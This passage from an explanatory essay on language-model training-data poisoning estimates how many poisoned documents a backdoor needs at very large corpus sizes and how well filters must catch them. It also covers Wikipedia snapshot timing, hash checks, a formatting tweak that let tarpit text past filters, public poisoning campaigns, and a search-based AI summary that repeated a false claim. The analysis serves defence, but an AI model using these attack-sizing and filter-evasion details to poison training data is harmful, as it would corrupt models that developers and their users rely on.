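The second way in was Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots, and a bad edit that is live when a snapshot is taken stays in it permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get changes into 6.5% of English articles. They calculated this from past edit records, without editing anything, and said that bans and limits on editing would make the figure unreachable in practice. Of the 35 other languages they checked, 22 were more exposed than English.

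According to Graf and colleagues, Wikipedia provides just 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so 6.5% of Wikipedia would be about 0.004% of the corpus. Wikipedia's small share is a protection under the rate hypothesis, but it is almost irrelevant under the count hypothesis, because 0.004% of a corpus of a billion documents is still more than 40,000 documents.

After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, the maintainers of six of the ten image collections published a cryptographic hash for each image, a short value that changes if the file changes in any way. The researchers also added an optional hash check to the most popular download tool. But three large collections released later in 2023 did not include hashes.

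Hash checks have a high rate of false alarms because harmless changes to an image, such as resizing, also change its hash. Of 2.9 million images from one 2018 collection that were still online in 2023, 1.8 million no longer matched the original files. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the images, although the researchers had found no example of the attack it was meant to stop.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" proposed holding each Wikipedia snapshot for a day and applying the corrections that trusted editors make in that time. It estimated that a day's wait would catch about 90% of the bad edits, compared with 50% after five minutes. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness.

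Neither remedy works for the open web, which now matters more to language models. Common Crawl has no trusted original to compare a page with and no editors to correct it.

### Corpora a hundred times larger

The largest pretraining corpus Souly and colleagues used had 260 billion tokens. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, says it pretrained both of its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens, at least 123 times as many. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists similar sizes for other recent corpora, from 14 trillion tokens for Google's Gemma 3 to 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3.

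In a corpus of 32 trillion tokens, 250 documents of 1,680 tokens would make up 0.0000013%. How many documents a gibberish backdoor would really need there depends on the exponent a in N* = c · nᵃ. The table starts from 250 documents at 260 billion tokens:

| Assumption | Poisoned documents at 32 trillion tokens |
|---|---|
| Constant count (a = 0) | 250 |
| a = 0.3, the most that the results along the Chinchilla line allow | about 1,100 |
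| a = 0.66, the most that the results at a fixed model size allow | about 6,000 |
| Constant rate (a = 1) | about 31,000 |
| 0.1% of tokens, the budget of Zhang and colleagues | about 19 million |

It is unclear which of the middle rows applies, because DeepSeek's models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and Souly and colleagues tested no models of this type. The larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, so 32 trillion training tokens is 20 per parameter, the Chinchilla ratio. The smaller one has 284 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token. If the parameters in use determine how quickly a model picks up a backdoor, the smaller model resembles the largest one in the 2025 experiment, trained on 123 times as much text, and the looser bound of 6,000 documents applies. Either row requires extrapolating far beyond the experiment,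 and even 6,000 documents is far fewer than the old percentage budget implied.

A bigger corpus helps the attacker only if the extra text comes from more of the web, which raises p. Developers also enlarge corpora by reusing existing collections. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model pretrained on 12.5 trillion tokens, about 70% of which came from a single collection released publicly by Nvidia. Reusing a collection doesn't help the attacker if its contents date from before the attack, but any poison already in it reaches every developer who uses it.

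### How much a filter has to catch

Suppose M poisoned documents arrive at a filter that catches a share r of them. The attack fails if

M(1 − r) < N*

The size of the corpus does not appear in this condition. Under the rate hypothesis N* would grow with the corpus, so a mediocre filter would become adequate as the corpus expanded. Under the count hypothesis the filter has to be just as good for 32 trillion tokens as for 12 billion:

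| Poisoned documents arriving | Catch rate needed if N* = 100 | If N* = 250 | If N* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 96% | 90% | 60% |
| 25,000 | 99.6% | 99% | 96% |
| 250,000 | 99.96% | 99.9% | 99.6% |

For gibberish, the column for 100 is the safer one to use, since the true threshold may be only just above 100. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need "near-perfect recall", which is true against an attacker who can deliver 250,000 documents, but most attackers probably can't. A filter that catches 99% of poisoned documents forces the attacker to deliver 100 times as many, which may make the attack not worth attempting.

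The pipeline that Graf and colleagues tested lost 96% of planted comments between the page and the corpus, though it did not screen for poison. Losses can be much smaller for other material. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied Poison Fountain, a service that feeds crawlers text and code with deliberate errors. They found defects in 66.5% of a sample of its code, yet 93.6% of the code passed the public filters of StarCoder2, an open code model, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. If filters caught 6.4% of poisoned documents, about 270 would have to arrive for 250 to get through.

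They also tested the output of a crawler tarpit, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. At first 16.4% of it passed the filters. After a trivial formatting change, 91.9% passed, although the text was still meaningless. Filters like these check whether a document has the form of good text and don't detect errors in its content.

Dedicated detectors have not done much better. *Homeopathic Learning* gave a reason to distrust filters that judge each example in isolation, and other fine-tuning results support this. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that most configurations of three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge found no poison when the poisoned training examples read like ordinary ones. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes poisoning that can survive defences applied to the data. Comparing examples with one another is more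 promising, because every poisoned document has to push the model in the same direction. *TraceGuard* (2026) does this for collections of captioned images and suppressed a range of attacks without being given the poisoning rate. However, it also removed good data from collections with no poison, and attackers who know the method remain a problem.

### False positives

The larger the corpus, the more clean documents a filter flags by mistake. A corpus of 32 trillion tokens holds about 19 billion documents of 1,680 tokens. If 2,500 of them are poisoned, a filter that catches 99% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones will flag 2,475 poisoned documents and about 19 million clean ones. Fewer than one in 7,000 flagged documents is poisoned, and there are too many for people to review.

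The developer could delete all 19 million documents, though, and lose only 0.1% of the corpus, far less than ordinary quality filters already discard. False positives therefore matter less in pretraining than in most security problems. The harm depends on which documents are removed. A filter that looks for strange strings would probably remove a disproportionate share of source code, technical identifiers and text in rare languages, which a developer may not be able to replace.

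### Duplicates, sources and weights

Deduplication, which removes copies and near-copies, stops an attacker from planting the same text many times. It had no effect on the survival of planted comments in the comment study, because the researchers compared whole documents and a page with a planted comment is mostly its own original text. Deduplicating by paragraph would catch a repeated comment, but not one reworded each time. The varied documents of Hu and colleagues would also get past paragraph-level deduplication.

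Developers can check where a text came from without having to recognise the poison. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the main text of a page, distrusting pages that accept anonymous posts, and comparing successive crawls of a page to flag newly added user text. About 85% of the pages with comments used WordPress, so stricter default settings in that one product could reduce the first factor in the inclusion estimate for much of the web. All these measures risk losing useful material, because people also explain things to each other in forums and comment threads.

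A developer can also change how often the model trains on a source. Using anonymous web text at a tenth of its usual rate reduces the expected poison from that text as much as a filter that catches 90% of it, without the need to detect any. Raising a source's weight has the opposite effect. If a developer repeats a source three times, 84 poisoned documents in it give the model about 250 exposures. Repeated exposures may have less effect than new documents, given how quickly models forget repeated passages. Still, developers usually repeat the sources they consider best, so those sources deserve the closest checks. The mixture for Motif 3, initially drawn from 19 datasets, changed continuously during training, so a document's influence depended partly on when its source was heavily weighted.

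### Public campaigns to poison training data

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. People now attempt such attacks openly. One project, Poison Fountain, aims to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", as quoted in Landymore's *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (2026). Website owners who join send AI crawlers to its stream of faulty text and code. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a wider effort to make future models less useful by feeding them bad information. By August 2026, a Reddit group about data poisoning had 46,000 followers, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026).

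Little of this material seems to have reached training data so far. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched Common Crawl's archives from January to June 2026 for pages from eight public addresses that Reddit users had named as serving it. They found 564 distinct documents, of which 495 came from one tarpit, 55 from another and 14 from Poison Fountain. The other five addresses had contributed nothing. One tarpit page from early 2025 had also got into FineWeb, a widely used open training corpus. These figures are a lower bound, because the search covered only known addresses and AI companies don't publish what their own crawlers collect.

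Comparing 564 with the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues is misleading, because those documents all taught the same association between one trigger and one behaviour. Poison Fountain's documents each contain different mistakes, and the tarpit pages are mostly noise meant to waste a crawler's time. Making a model worse in general is closer to the problem that Steinhardt and colleagues analysed in 2017, where the damage depended on the poisoned fraction. For this kind of campaign the percentage is probably still the right unit, and a few hundred pages among trillions of tokens should do very little. For a campaign built around a single trigger or a single false claim, the number of documents could matter more than the percentage.

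The movement's best-known success came through web search, not training. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI summary stated that President Trump had died of rabies, after Reddit users had spread a similar false story about the vice president (Dellinger, 2026, *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*). A system that searches the web reads such pages while it composes its answer, so a few of them can be enough to mislead it, regardless of the poison count or poisoning rate in its training data.
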